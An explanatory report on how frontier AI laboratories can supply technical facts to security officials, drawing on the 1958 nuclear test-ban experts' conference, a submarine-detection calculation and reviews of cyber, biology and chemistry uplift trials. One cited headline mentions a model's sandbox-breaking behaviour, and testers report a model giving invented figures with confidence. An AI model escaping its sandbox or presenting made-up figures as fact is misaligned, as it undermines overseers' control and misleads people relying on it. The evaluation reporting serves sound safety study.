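# How frontier AI laboratories can inform security decision-makers, and where their responsibility ends

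## Why security officials depend on AI companies for technical facts

Frontier AI laboratories are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Governments now have to judge what these models mean for their armed forces, intelligence services, nuclear deterrents and treaties. For example, a navy that orders submarines today will use them for decades, so it has to guess how quickly the science of detecting submarines will advance. Experiments can partly answer whether AI will speed up that science, but most of the people equipped to run them work for a handful of private firms.

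AI laboratories build the models and test them before release, and defence and intelligence officials have to plan around the results. Government testers check some of the companies' findings; in the United States the main one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. Legislators approve funding, write the rules and oversee the other groups, often with little technical help of their own. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 2026) that it would help oversight bodies build expertise in AI. The arrangement is slightly odd because those bodies also oversee OpenAI's own government business.

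### Who knows what

Government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear technology, and the early internet grew out of Pentagon research, but private companies have led the development of AI. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 study by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls the result "a public problem in private hands". According to the study, the United States houses about 74 percent of the world's AI computing power, and private companies own almost 94 percent of that share.

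Model development is at least as concentrated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable AI models released in 2025. Companies produced 87, universities produced one, and the other seven came from joint projects and other developers. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the exact share depends on its judgment, but companies would outnumber universities on any reasonable list. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training duration for several of their largest models.

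Outsiders can query a released model without knowing how it was built, but they can't query an unreleased one unless the developer grants access. So an official who wants to know what next year's systems will do has to ask someone who already has one. When Egan and colleagues wrote, the US federal government got most of its answers through voluntary commitments, which the researchers expected to weaken as companies had more to lose from openness.

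The companies, in turn, lack the government's secrets about weapons and its experience of defending against them. Since early 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads, to find out whether its models pose nuclear risks. Egan and colleagues think this assessment would be impossible without government expertise. Jim Mitre, a vice president at RAND, the policy research institute, describes technologists who are "a little out of their depth" on national security and a security community that often does not know where the technology is heading.

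### OpenAI's paper of February 2026

On 6 February 2026 OpenAI published its own account of the problem. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) sets out to identify the technical uncertainties that matter most for relations between states. A technical uncertainty here is an open question about what AI can do, at what cost and when, that measurement or experiment could narrow. The lead author, Jason Pruet, is a physicist who came to OpenAI from the US national laboratories and the intelligence community, according to Josh Achiam in the company newsletter *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*. Pruet's three co-authors are Anna Makanju, Jonathan Reiber and Achiam himself.

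The paper draws on interviews with senior figures in security, economics and science, 18 of whom it thanks by name. They include H. R. McMaster, a former national security advisor; Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy; Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense; Anne Neuberger, who handled cyber policy at the White House; and four senior people from the Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories. The group is well informed but narrow. All of them work at American institutions, one is OpenAI's own chief economist, and none is a serving commander or legislator. The paper presents the interviews as quotations and general impressions, without tallies, so they show what worries experienced people more than how common each worry is.

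Security officials hear conflicting claims about AI, and they cannot plan for all of them. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called the problem "massive uncertainty" and said decision-makers are torn between claims that AI "will end the human race" and claims that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". Pruet and colleagues contrast two more sober views. Microsoft's chief executive wants to compress 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, while the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI might slow science down by letting researchers get good predictions out of wrong theories.

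Uncertainty about new weapons is not new, but the paper argues that AI's possible effects span a wider range. Lasers and hypersonic missiles are also hard to predict, but nobody seriously argues over whether they will let small groups undermine states, as people do about AI. The paper adds that doubt on this scale may already have produced a "false stability", in which governments put off costly preparation because it looks premature, and lose the time they would need to adapt.

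Some of the people Pruet and colleagues interviewed doubted that missing facts were the main problem. Danzig thought the military effect of AI would depend less on the technology than on how well the armed services absorb it. Another expert said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." If that is right, a laboratory could publish excellent measurements and change very little. Pruet and colleagues accept the point and recommend giving officials safe settings in which to use the models themselves. This is slightly at odds with their main thesis that the security community needs better information from the laboratories in order to act.

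They end with a claim about their own industry, that AI companies "are not responsible for international security" but have an essential role in supplying the technical foundations, meaning the tested facts on which leaders can base policy. Whether companies can fill that role depends on whether laboratories can produce facts that officials can use and trust. The claim that they are not responsible for security is convenient for the company making it, which is a good reason to examine it closely, though not a reason to think it false.

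### Facts, assessments and decisions

Treating technical facts, strategic assessments and political decisions as the same kind of statement causes much confusion. A technical fact is a result that a competent outsider could reproduce, stated with its conditions and margin of error. A strategic assessment is a judgment about what that fact means for a contest between states, and it also requires knowledge of the rival's forces, intentions and likely countermoves. A political decision settles what to do, and therefore how much risk a country will accept and who bears it.

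Suppose a laboratory finds that its model can break into 30 of 100 test networks without human help. That is a fact about the model and those networks. It takes a further assessment to judge whether a rival with the same model could blind an air defence system in a crisis, and the laboratory has only part of the information needed. Elected officials should decide whether to spend money on defences, restrict the model or seek an agreement with the rival.

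Experts can easily cross the boundaries without noticing. In *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, a history of early efforts to police a nuclear test ban, Richards and Zavales (1996) write that this usually happens when experts go from measuring a capability to ruling on whether it is good enough, which is a political question. The negotiations they describe went wrong in this way.

### The 1958 Conference of Experts

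By 1958 fallout from nuclear tests had made a test ban popular, but the United States wanted a control system before any agreement, while the Soviet Union wanted the agreement first. On 8 April President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides study detection. He repeated the offer in a letter of 28 April, calling such studies "necessary preliminaries" to putting political decisions into effect. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviets took this phrase to mean that a treaty would follow as a matter of course, while the Americans meant to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

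Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, at first objected that ending nuclear tests was a political matter, not a scientific one, but he gave way in May. Eisenhower, in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958), then asked for experts of "special competence" who would reach "scientific, not political, conclusions". His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told reporters that he foresaw no need to give them political guidance. The choice of delegates suggests that others in Washington were less sure. Barth points out in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the American team consisted of one opponent of a ban (Ernest Lawrence), one moderate supporter (Robert Bacher) and a neutral chairman (James Fisk). The Soviets brought a senior diplomat.

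Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. They agreed fairly easily that sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris would reveal most explosions in the air, and that sound waves in the water would reveal those at sea. Underground tests were harder, because a deep explosion leaves only seismic waves, and earthquakes make those too. The one accepted way to tell them apart was the direction of the first movement. An explosion pushes rock outward on all sides, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, whereas an earthquake should make it first move down at some of them. The experts decided that the method needed five stations with a clear signal. They had only one real underground nuclear explosion to check their reasoning against, the 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier, of September 1957.

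The Soviets then proposed a network of 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 posts worldwide. The Soviet chairman, Yevgeny Fedorov, said his government could not accept that number. William Penney, who led the British delegates, proposed 160 to 170 posts on land, plus ten ships, to identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more, and both sides agreed. There was a seismological trade-off between the number of posts and the smallest explosion they could identify. The five-kiloton threshold was a compromise that two governments could accept, but the experts' report presented it as a technical finding.

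The system would still leave 20 to 100 suspicious events a year for inspectors to visit, and the conference did not settle who could order a visit. People reached opposite conclusions from the same document. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for the CIA, Scoville judged that with inspections the system would deter secret tests above one kiloton, and that the Soviets had no plan to cheat at the time. The physicist Edward Teller, who wanted testing to continue, compared the two sides to a bootlegger and the police and thought the bootlegger had the advantage.

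Treaty talks opened on 31 October 1958. Earlier that month the United States had set off more underground explosions in Nevada, in the Hardtack II series, and the new seismic records did not fit the conclusions the experts had reached that summer. The peak signal was about 60 percent of what Rainier had led them to expect. The first movement, on which the whole method of identification depended, was also weaker relative to the rest of the signal. American seismologists concluded that what the conference had said about five kilotons held only at about 20 kilotons.

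The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records senior officials discussing what to do with this news at the end of December. Fisk told them that the new data were much better than Rainier's but that further tests could raise or lower the estimate. They agreed to brief the Soviets privately and then publish the results "as facts without setting forth any particular conclusions". Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, asked how airtight a control system had to be. That question could not be answered from seismic data, and the president's science advisers had set out several policies compatible with the same data: ban only atmospheric tests for now, add instruments and stations, or make better use of inspections. A few months later, *Note From Smith to Gray*, a White House memorandum, summarised how two departments had responded to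 the same scientific report on improving the network. State wanted to publish it and study detection further, with the Soviets if they were willing. Defense wanted a treaty that covered only those underground tests the existing design could identify, at about 20 kilotons.

In Geneva the correction did great damage. The Soviets had accepted the 1958 report as the basis for a treaty, and for months they refused to look at the new evidence. When their scientists finally met the Americans again, in late 1959, the two delegations fitted different lines to largely the same explosions. With *M* for seismic magnitude and *Y* for yield in kilotons, they proposed:

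- United States: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet Union: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

At 20 kilotons the American and Soviet lines nearly agree, giving magnitudes of 4.95 and 5.07. At one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2, and this gap matters because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. On the American line, about 25,000 earthquakes a year would be at least as strong as a one-kiloton test, while the Soviets' final figure was 3,000. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed sharply among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. He found no sign in the records that either side argued in bad faith, and the data were thin enough to allow both readings.

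In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), Eisenhower blamed "politically guided Soviet experts" for harming the talks and declared the United States free to resume testing. The Geneva conference broke up in January 1962. The treaty of 1963 banned tests in the air, under water and in space, but not underground. Doubts about seismic monitoring were one reason among several. Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet soil, while Khrushchev offered two or three, and the Senate might well have rejected a full ban anyway. Still, Richards and Zavales think the belief that monitoring was inadequate did much to prevent a complete ban. More than 1,500 underground tests followed over the next three decades.

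The belief was largely mistaken. In 1959 the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the number was about zero. The network the experts designed in 1958 was never built, but Richards and Zavales conclude that it would have performed far better than its designers promised. The correction, based on a handful of explosions, was therefore less accurate than the first estimate, which was based on only one.

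### Where the comparison with AI fails

Pruet and colleagues write that security policy now depends on technical input from AI laboratories, just as Cold War thinking about deterrence depended on input from nuclear scientists. But in 1958, governments chose their scientific advisers, owned the bombs, and ran the tests that produced the data. Some advisers had strong institutional loyalties, and Lawrence's laboratory designed weapons, but none had a product to sell to the officials they advised. A rival delegation with its own seismologists also challenged every number they presented.

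OpenAI chose the paper's authors and questions. On 27 February 2026, three weeks after the paper appeared, the company agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks (Kara, 2026, *OpenAI-DoW Deal*). When such a company tells officials that AI may decide the balance of power, it is also describing a product it sells. The claim may still be true, but officials cannot easily check it, because the company holds the unreleased models and most of the test results.

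AI models can also go out of date quickly. Seismologists could argue about the Rainier nuclear test for years because the rock under Nevada stayed the same, but a laboratory may replace a model within months of measuring it. By the time officials understand the result, they may be planning around a system that nobody uses any more.

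## Turning a security decision into a question a laboratory can answer

Because models change within months, it is better for officials to start with the decision and work back to the measurement than to wait for interesting results and then work out what to do with them. In decision theory, information is worth paying for only if some possible result would change what someone does. For example, if a navy would buy the same submarines whether a model scored 20 or 90 percent on a physics test, it does not need the score to make that decision.

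The procedure has four steps:

1. Name the decision, the person who makes it and the last date on which that person can still choose.
2. Find the technical fact on which the choice turns.
3. Find the value of that fact at which the choice would change.
4. Ask whether a laboratory can measure the fact before the deadline, and closely enough to show on which side of that value it lies.

Officials have to set the value themselves, because it depends on how much risk they will accept, and they often leave this until last. Four months after the experts in the test-ban talks had finished designing a control system, Herter was still asking how airtight such a system had to be.

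### The three pathways

Pruet and colleagues supply many of the questions this procedure needs, though they do not set out the procedure itself. They group the open questions by the pathway through which AI could change relations between states. AI could affect deterrence, which means dissuading an attack by making it likely to fail or to bring punishment. It could also affect the resources that make a state powerful and a state's understanding of its rivals.

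| Pathway | Technical uncertainties | What depends on them |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence and the projection of force | When and how AI will speed up militarily useful science; how far it will lower the resources needed for cyber, chemical, biological and other attacks; what would let it outdo people at strategy and negotiation | Timing of shifts in the military balance; whether current defence plans still work; who can cause large-scale harm |
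| Resources for national power | Whether computing power becomes decisive; how far inference compute (the computing power that runs trained models) shapes growth and military advantage; how much computing and research the key capabilities need; how costs will change | Which states can keep up; how fast capabilities spread; incentives to race or to strike first |
| Understanding of the competitive environment | Whether AI can infer protected information from unprotected information; how well it turns mixed and deceptive data into good options; how far it shortens decisions; whether major discoveries can happen unseen in a data centre; how well it predicts and shapes behaviour | How long secrets last; warning of surprises; the risk of misreading a rival in a crisis |

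Most of these questions are too broad to measure as they stand. No experiment could show whether computing power will be "decisive", since that depends on who is competing and over what. Pruet and colleagues narrow the question to whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI computing power could make discoveries decisively faster. A laboratory could test part of that by giving the same research problems to teams with different amounts of computing power. Defence officials would still have to decide how much faster counts as decisive.

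### The submarine calculation

The paper opens with a more specific example. Pruet and colleagues suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. This would matter because submarines carrying nuclear missiles deter an attack only while the attacker cannot find and destroy them first.

The United States plans to replace its 14 Ohio-class missile submarines with 12 new Columbia-class boats. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025) puts the cost of buying them at about $126 billion. The Department of Defense's *SSBN 826 SAR DEC 2022* (2022), a progress report on the programme, says the boats are meant to remain survivable through 2080. Officials have known for years that better detection could undermine this plan. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon called the submarines "virtually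 undetectable" at present but promised to keep hedging against advances in submarine hunting.

So the decision is how much to spend on the hedge, such as a second deterrent force that could take over if the submarines became easy to find. The deadline depends on how long that force would take to build. The Navy bought the first Columbia-class submarine in fiscal year 2021 and planned its first patrol for late 2030 or 2031. In early 2026 the boat was about 65 percent complete, and an admiral told Breaking Defense (2026) to expect delivery in 2028. If a second force also took about ten years, officials would have to commit the money by about 2030 to have it ready in 2040. That is a sensible target because the last Ohio-class boat reaches the end of its service life that year.

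Let *k* be the factor by which AI speeds up undersea sensing research from 2030 onward. The ten years to 2040 then bring 10*k* years of progress at the old pace, so the science of 2040 matches what people would otherwise have expected in the year 2030 + 10*k*. Similarly, the science otherwise expected in 2080 arrives in the year 2030 + 50/*k*.

| *k* | Science in 2040 matches that otherwise expected in | The science of 2080 arrives in |
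|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 2040 | 2080 |
| 2 | 2050 | 2055 |
| 5 | 2080 | 2040 |
| 10 | 2130 | 2035 |

The paper's startling claim is that, with *k* = 10, sensing science would reach the level otherwise expected fifty years after the boats' planned retirement before the last boat had made its first deployment. The official does not need to know whether *k* is 10, because *k* = 5 is already enough to bring the science of 2080 forward to 2040. The useful question is therefore whether *k* is near 5.

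This makes the laboratory's job easier in some cases than in others. An estimate of 1.2 to 2 would be enough to settle the matter for 2040, and so would an estimate of 7 to 20. An estimate of 4 to 6 would not be enough, even though it is much narrower than 7 to 20.

An upper limit on *k* might also be enough. Suppose that sea trials and prototype building take up 30 percent of research time and that AI cannot speed them up. Even if AI made all the other work instantaneous, research as a whole would be only 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as fast. A laboratory could then rule out *k* = 5 without measuring *k*, although it would need naval engineers to confirm the 30 percent.

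The threshold of 5 also depends on the choice of 2040. At *k* = 2, the science of 2080 still arrives in 2055, when the boats should have 25 years of service left. An official who could replace them by then can accept a *k* of 2, but one who couldn't should set a lower threshold. Since officials must move the money by about 2030, the laboratory must estimate *k* before the acceleration has happened. Comparing researchers who work with and without today's models gives a starting point, but the estimate will be partly a forecast.

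### What the calculation assumes

The arithmetic is simple because it takes a great deal for granted:

- AI's effect begins in 2030 and *k* stays constant afterwards.
- Progress accumulates evenly, so that a "year of research" is a meaningful unit.
- Research on hiding submarines does not speed up as well.
- The detection science otherwise expected in 2080 would be good enough to endanger the boats.

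The assumption about the science of 2080 is probably the weakest. If the Navy wants boats that survive through 2080, its designers presumably mean them to withstand the sensors of that year. If so, at *k* = 5, sensors would reach that level in 2040, but the boats might stay hidden for a good while longer.

Experts disagree about when submarines would become easier to find, even if AI did not speed up progress. Analysts at the Hoover Institution think that quantum sensors, seabed sensors and underwater drones might transform submarine operations in the late 2030s and 2040s, though all of these face serious development problems. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, is far more sceptical. He examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that detection improves only from using AI to process passive sonar, which listens for the noise a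 submarine makes. He calls this improvement evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

These views imply very different thresholds. If a dangerous sensor would otherwise arrive in 2045, a *k* of 1.5 brings it forward to 2040. If it would otherwise take until 2080, *k* has to be 5 for it to arrive by 2040. If physics rules such a sensor out, no value of *k* matters. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) emphasizes that, for now, the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent. Sanchez's reassurance is therefore weaker where it rests on the slowness of research than where it rests on physics, because thirty years of work at today's pace would take six at *k* = 5. A laboratory can help estimate the pace of research, but it has no special knowledge of what is physically possible in the ocean.

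Pruet and colleagues do suggest one physical route. Superconducting sensors are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance a metal hull causes, but today they need deep cooling, which makes them awkward to use at sea. AI is starting to show promise in the search for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, although nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when Pruet and colleagues wrote. A laboratory could study that search directly, and the Navy would probably learn more from this than from an average *k* for all of undersea sensing.

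Even after a real breakthrough, a country would have to manufacture the sensor in quantity, spread it across an ocean, keep it powered and connected, and then get a weapon to the submarine before it moved. In *Statement for the Record*, Erickson (2026), a specialist on the Chinese navy, describes China's submarine hunting as uneven but improving. China is building layers of detection inside the First Island Chain, the line of islands that runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines, and is much weaker beyond it. American missile submarines can hide in the open ocean, so after years of research China would still need years to install sensors there. The US Navy would need that time, because it cannot build a new class of submarine quickly either.

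### Which questions belong to whom

A frontier AI laboratory can answer some of the questions behind a security decision without help. It can measure how much faster a team solves a materials problem with its model, what the model costs to run, and how often the model recommends a sound plan after someone has planted false reports in its data. The laboratory owns the model, so it can repeat these tests whenever the model changes.

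Answering other questions requires government secrets. To say whether a better sensor would find a Columbia-class boat, someone has to know how quiet the boat is and how far existing sensors reach. Rival navies have good reason to hide such figures. Horowitz (2026), a former Pentagon official, writes in *Testimony Prepared for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that China is partway through an undersea expansion meant to undermine American superiority. A laboratory also cannot tell whether its model has correctly guessed a state secret unless somebody who knows the secret checks. The government therefore has to supply the test for the company's model, and they may not be able to publish the result.

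Laboratories have no special competence in other matters, such as what an adversary intends, what its doctrine tells commanders to do, and how much risk a country should accept. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* uses a standard formula in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence, and threat covers both intentions and capabilities. AI companies can supply part of the information about capabilities, but they cannot measure intentions. Because the terms are multiplied, a mistake about intentions can make the risk estimate badly wrong even when capabilities have been measured very carefully. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* adds that there is no single "deterrence" and no single "military AI", so the effect of one on the other depends on the strategic context as well as the technology.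 A company that announces that AI threatens the submarine deterrent is therefore also making claims about acoustics and Chinese intentions, and it can vouch only for the part about AI.

### Danzig's objection

Danzig thinks the armed services' ability to absorb the technology matters more than the technology itself. He told Pruet and colleagues that a feast is no use to someone whose "jaw is wired shut". He had made the argument at more length in July 2025, in ChinaTalk's podcast interview *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. New companies replace old ones that fail to adapt, he argued, but a navy has no such competitors and has to reform itself. He said that too few senior officers understand AI. He also said that the Army focuses on land and the Navy on the sea, while cyber operations have no service of their own and so are neglected in budgets and promotions. Teddy Collins, a co-host who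 had helped write the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, recalled officials who agreed that AI would be a very big deal and then proposed to speed up one process by 30 percent.

Danzig is largely right about decisions concerning a country's own forces. A headquarters that cannot use this year's model gains little from learning that next year's will be twice as good. The procedure still works here, but it leads to a different fact, perhaps how many months a staff needs before it plans better with the model than without it. The armed forces would have to measure that themselves, with a laboratory's help.

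The objection has less force against the submarine example, because the danger there comes from a rival adopting AI, not from the Navy adopting it. Slow adoption also makes early evidence more valuable, because an institution that takes ten years to change needs the evidence sooner than one that takes two. Danzig's own case for hurrying also depends on technical claims. He argues that AI automates both the attack and the defence of software, and that whoever achieves this first gains a large but temporary advantage. How long that advantage lasts would be well worth measuring.

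### False stability and the case for acting now

Strategists call a situation stable when no nuclear-armed state gains by striking first or by racing to arm. In the "false stability" that Pruet and colleagues describe, governments keep to the existing plan because scientists cannot tell them whether AI will defeat it. But keeping to the plan is also a bet, which in the submarine case is that *k* will stay close to 1. In the newsletter that Achiam introduced, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, wrote that the wide range of uncertainty is itself a source of strategic risk.

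The idea is plausible but hard to test. If Danzig is right about military institutions, they would delay change even with perfect information, and the calm would come more from habit than from uncertainty. Uncertainty may also help prevent war. Pruet and colleagues point out that a state that believes it has time to respond is less likely to attack preemptively, before its rival gains an expected advantage. A credible announcement that *k* is 8 could destroy that belief in the weaker state. Pruet and colleagues reply, in effect, that the sooner governments know, the longer they have to take measures that preserve stability. This is reasonable if the news arrives in a quiet year and governments use the time, but they do not say what should happen if it arrives in a crisis.

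Others think governments should stop waiting. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos, argues that the current American defence programme cannot by itself preserve security against AI-enabled threats. The Federation of American Scientists warns that waiting for definitive evidence may carry risks. Danzig told ChinaTalk that he pressed the Joint Staff in the 1990s to vaccinate some troops against anthrax. Some officers preferred to wait for a vaccine against every biological threat, an idea that the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg dismissed as a fantasy.

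Pruet and colleagues similarly write that clarifying timescales may not matter much for action, because the debate over when far more capable AI will arrive has narrowed to two years or ten, and institutions take longer than either to change. The submarine numbers partly support this. With *k* = 5, an acceleration that starts in 2028 brings the science of 2080 to about 2038, and one that starts in 2036 brings it to about 2045. Both dates fall within fifteen years of the first patrol. With a start in 2030, lowering *k* from 5 to 2 moves the date from 2040 to 2055. So the start date matters less than the size of the acceleration, which still needs to be measured.

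How long officials can wait for that measurement depends on how much it would cost to act without it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that losing the submarines' secrecy would cost $100 billion, that a hedge would prevent the whole loss, and that experts put the chance of the loss between 5 and 60 percent. A $1 billion hedge is worth buying if the chance is above 1 percent, so officials should buy it now without waiting for more research. A $30 billion hedge is worth buying only if the chance is above 30 percent, and the experts' range is too wide to show whether it is. Training staff, running joint tests with laboratories and paying for design studies are cheap enough to start now. A second deterrent force is expensive, so before committing to it officials need a better estimate of *k* from the laboratories and a better account of future sensors from naval scientists.

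## Measuring effects on weapons and military science

Frontier laboratories have more practice measuring how much their models help with dangerous tasks than measuring the pace of research. Before releasing a model, they test whether it could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. They aim to measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with the model than with the tools they already had. With enough uplift, a small group without weapons scientists might succeed where it would otherwise fail. A state that already employs such scientists would mostly gain speed, so the quantity to measure in that case is *k*, the factor by which AI accelerates research.

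### The ladder of evidence

Four kinds of evidence bear on uplift. They form a ladder, because each tells officials more about real danger than the one before and is harder to get:

1. Knowledge tests: researchers ask the model questions that experts find hard.
2. Realistic tasks: the model does a piece of the work itself, such as finding a flaw in a program.
3. Controlled uplift trials: researchers assign people at random to work with or without the model, then compare the results.
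4. Observed misuse: companies or governments catch real people trying to do harm with a model.

Low scores on knowledge tests used to be reassuring, because a model that does not know virology cannot teach it. Models have since overtaken experts on such tests. METR (2026), a research group that tests frontier models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 system card (a laboratory's report on a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards) that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test with images, on which experts averaged 0.221. These scores show that the models have the knowledge, but not whether a beginner could ask for it, notice a wrong answer and carry out the instructions by hand.

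Cyber skills are the easiest to test realistically because the real work happens on a computer. In November 2026 Anthropic tested how many of 1,829 software vulnerabilities, already found and published by other people, Claude Mythos 5.2 could find again. It found 89.6 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, found 81.3 percent.

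Because these flaws were public, the models may have read about some of them in training. A useful comparison comes from Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, who told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in scans of Firefox, even though earlier rounds had already removed the easier bugs. Neither result shows that the model could break into a defended network, which also requires turning a flaw into a working attack, getting past other defences and avoiding notice. Defenders can use the same model to find the flaws first, so the effect on security also depends on how quickly they fix them.

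Realistic tasks in biology are harder to score. Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one long virology exercise, compared with 0.81 for an earlier model. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic attributed the lower score to shorter answers, which left out small steps that earn points. The newer model was probably no worse at virology. Anthropic also plans to drop an automated test of DNA design, because a design can pass the grader and still not work in a living cell.

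### Uplift trials in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest trial so far in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that causes no disease. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

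Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). But more of the AI group succeeded in growing cells (68.8 percent compared with 55.3 percent), and they did so about six days sooner on average. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

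Very few participants completed the core tasks, so the headline comparison is weak. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete them. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula for a one-sided test, they would have needed roughly 250 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

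Even so, the trial was good enough for some decisions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's report *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. The upper limit of 2.62 is well below that. An official who would act only if the risk doubled could therefore decide not to act on beginners' use of mid-2025 models, although nobody could say whether their uplift was zero or twofold.

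That answer is now dated, because four new frontier models launched during the trial, by METR's count. The participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. They had to learn to use the models as they went, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Someone with more practice might have got more out of the same models. Such a trial therefore also measures elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability.

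Beginners gain far more from AI when the whole task is on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices, 47 of whom could program, on eight sets of biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares this result with that of Hong and colleagues. The difference makes sense because a model can supply the answer to a written problem, while laboratory work also requires someone to keep the cells alive. Both groups in the physical trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. The models also recommended wrong materials, and beginners had trouble noticing.

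People with training can catch more of these errors. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with PhDs tried to write out a difficult virology procedure, though none produced a complete one. Graders looked for 18 kinds of mistake, each serious enough to make the procedure fail. Twelve people working with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these mistakes, significantly fewer than the six who had only the internet. Ten people with the older Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and ten with the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. Anthropic's models are unlikely to have got worse and then better at virology, so some of this variation is noise or a result of the schedule, which let the Opus 4.5 group spread its 16 hours over four days and the others over three.

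Results also depend on what researchers compare the model with. Hong and colleagues used internet access without AI as the baseline, and Anthropic's biological assessment in April used the tools available in 2023. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a model called Beam with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Ten novices worked with each model for five hours on a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. Beam's developers concluded that neither model gives novices material help. That may be right, but a test on which nearly everyone scores zero cannot show which model helps more.

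Officials should choose the baseline for comparison according to the decision they face. If they are deciding whether a company may release Beam, they need to know what it adds to the models people already have. A decision about stockpiling vaccines calls for a comparison with a world without AI, because the threat comes from all the models together. Even if each release adds almost nothing to the one before, a series of releases could add up to a large change.

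Rigorous trials are also slow and expensive. The trial by Hong and colleagues took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR, while companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR proposes running separate trials about twice a year, perhaps funded jointly by the companies, to check whether the quicker tests are still reliable. This works if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, but it works badly for an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run the trained parameters and the developer cannot recall them. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of Anthropic's September findings, wants the company to run larger human trials and let others assess the risk independently.

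### Chemical weapons and observed misuse

The public evidence on chemical weapons relies more on expert opinion. In June 2026, the specialists who tested Claude Mythos 5 rated its help at or near the level of a human specialist, higher than the typical rating in biology. In a separate exercise, people with PhDs in other fields did significantly better with the model than a control group that had only the internet. The testers also reported arithmetic errors and invented figures, which the model presented as confidently as real ones.

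Three months later, two chemists compared Mythos 5.1 to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it zero out of four. With so few raters, replacing one could change the finding.

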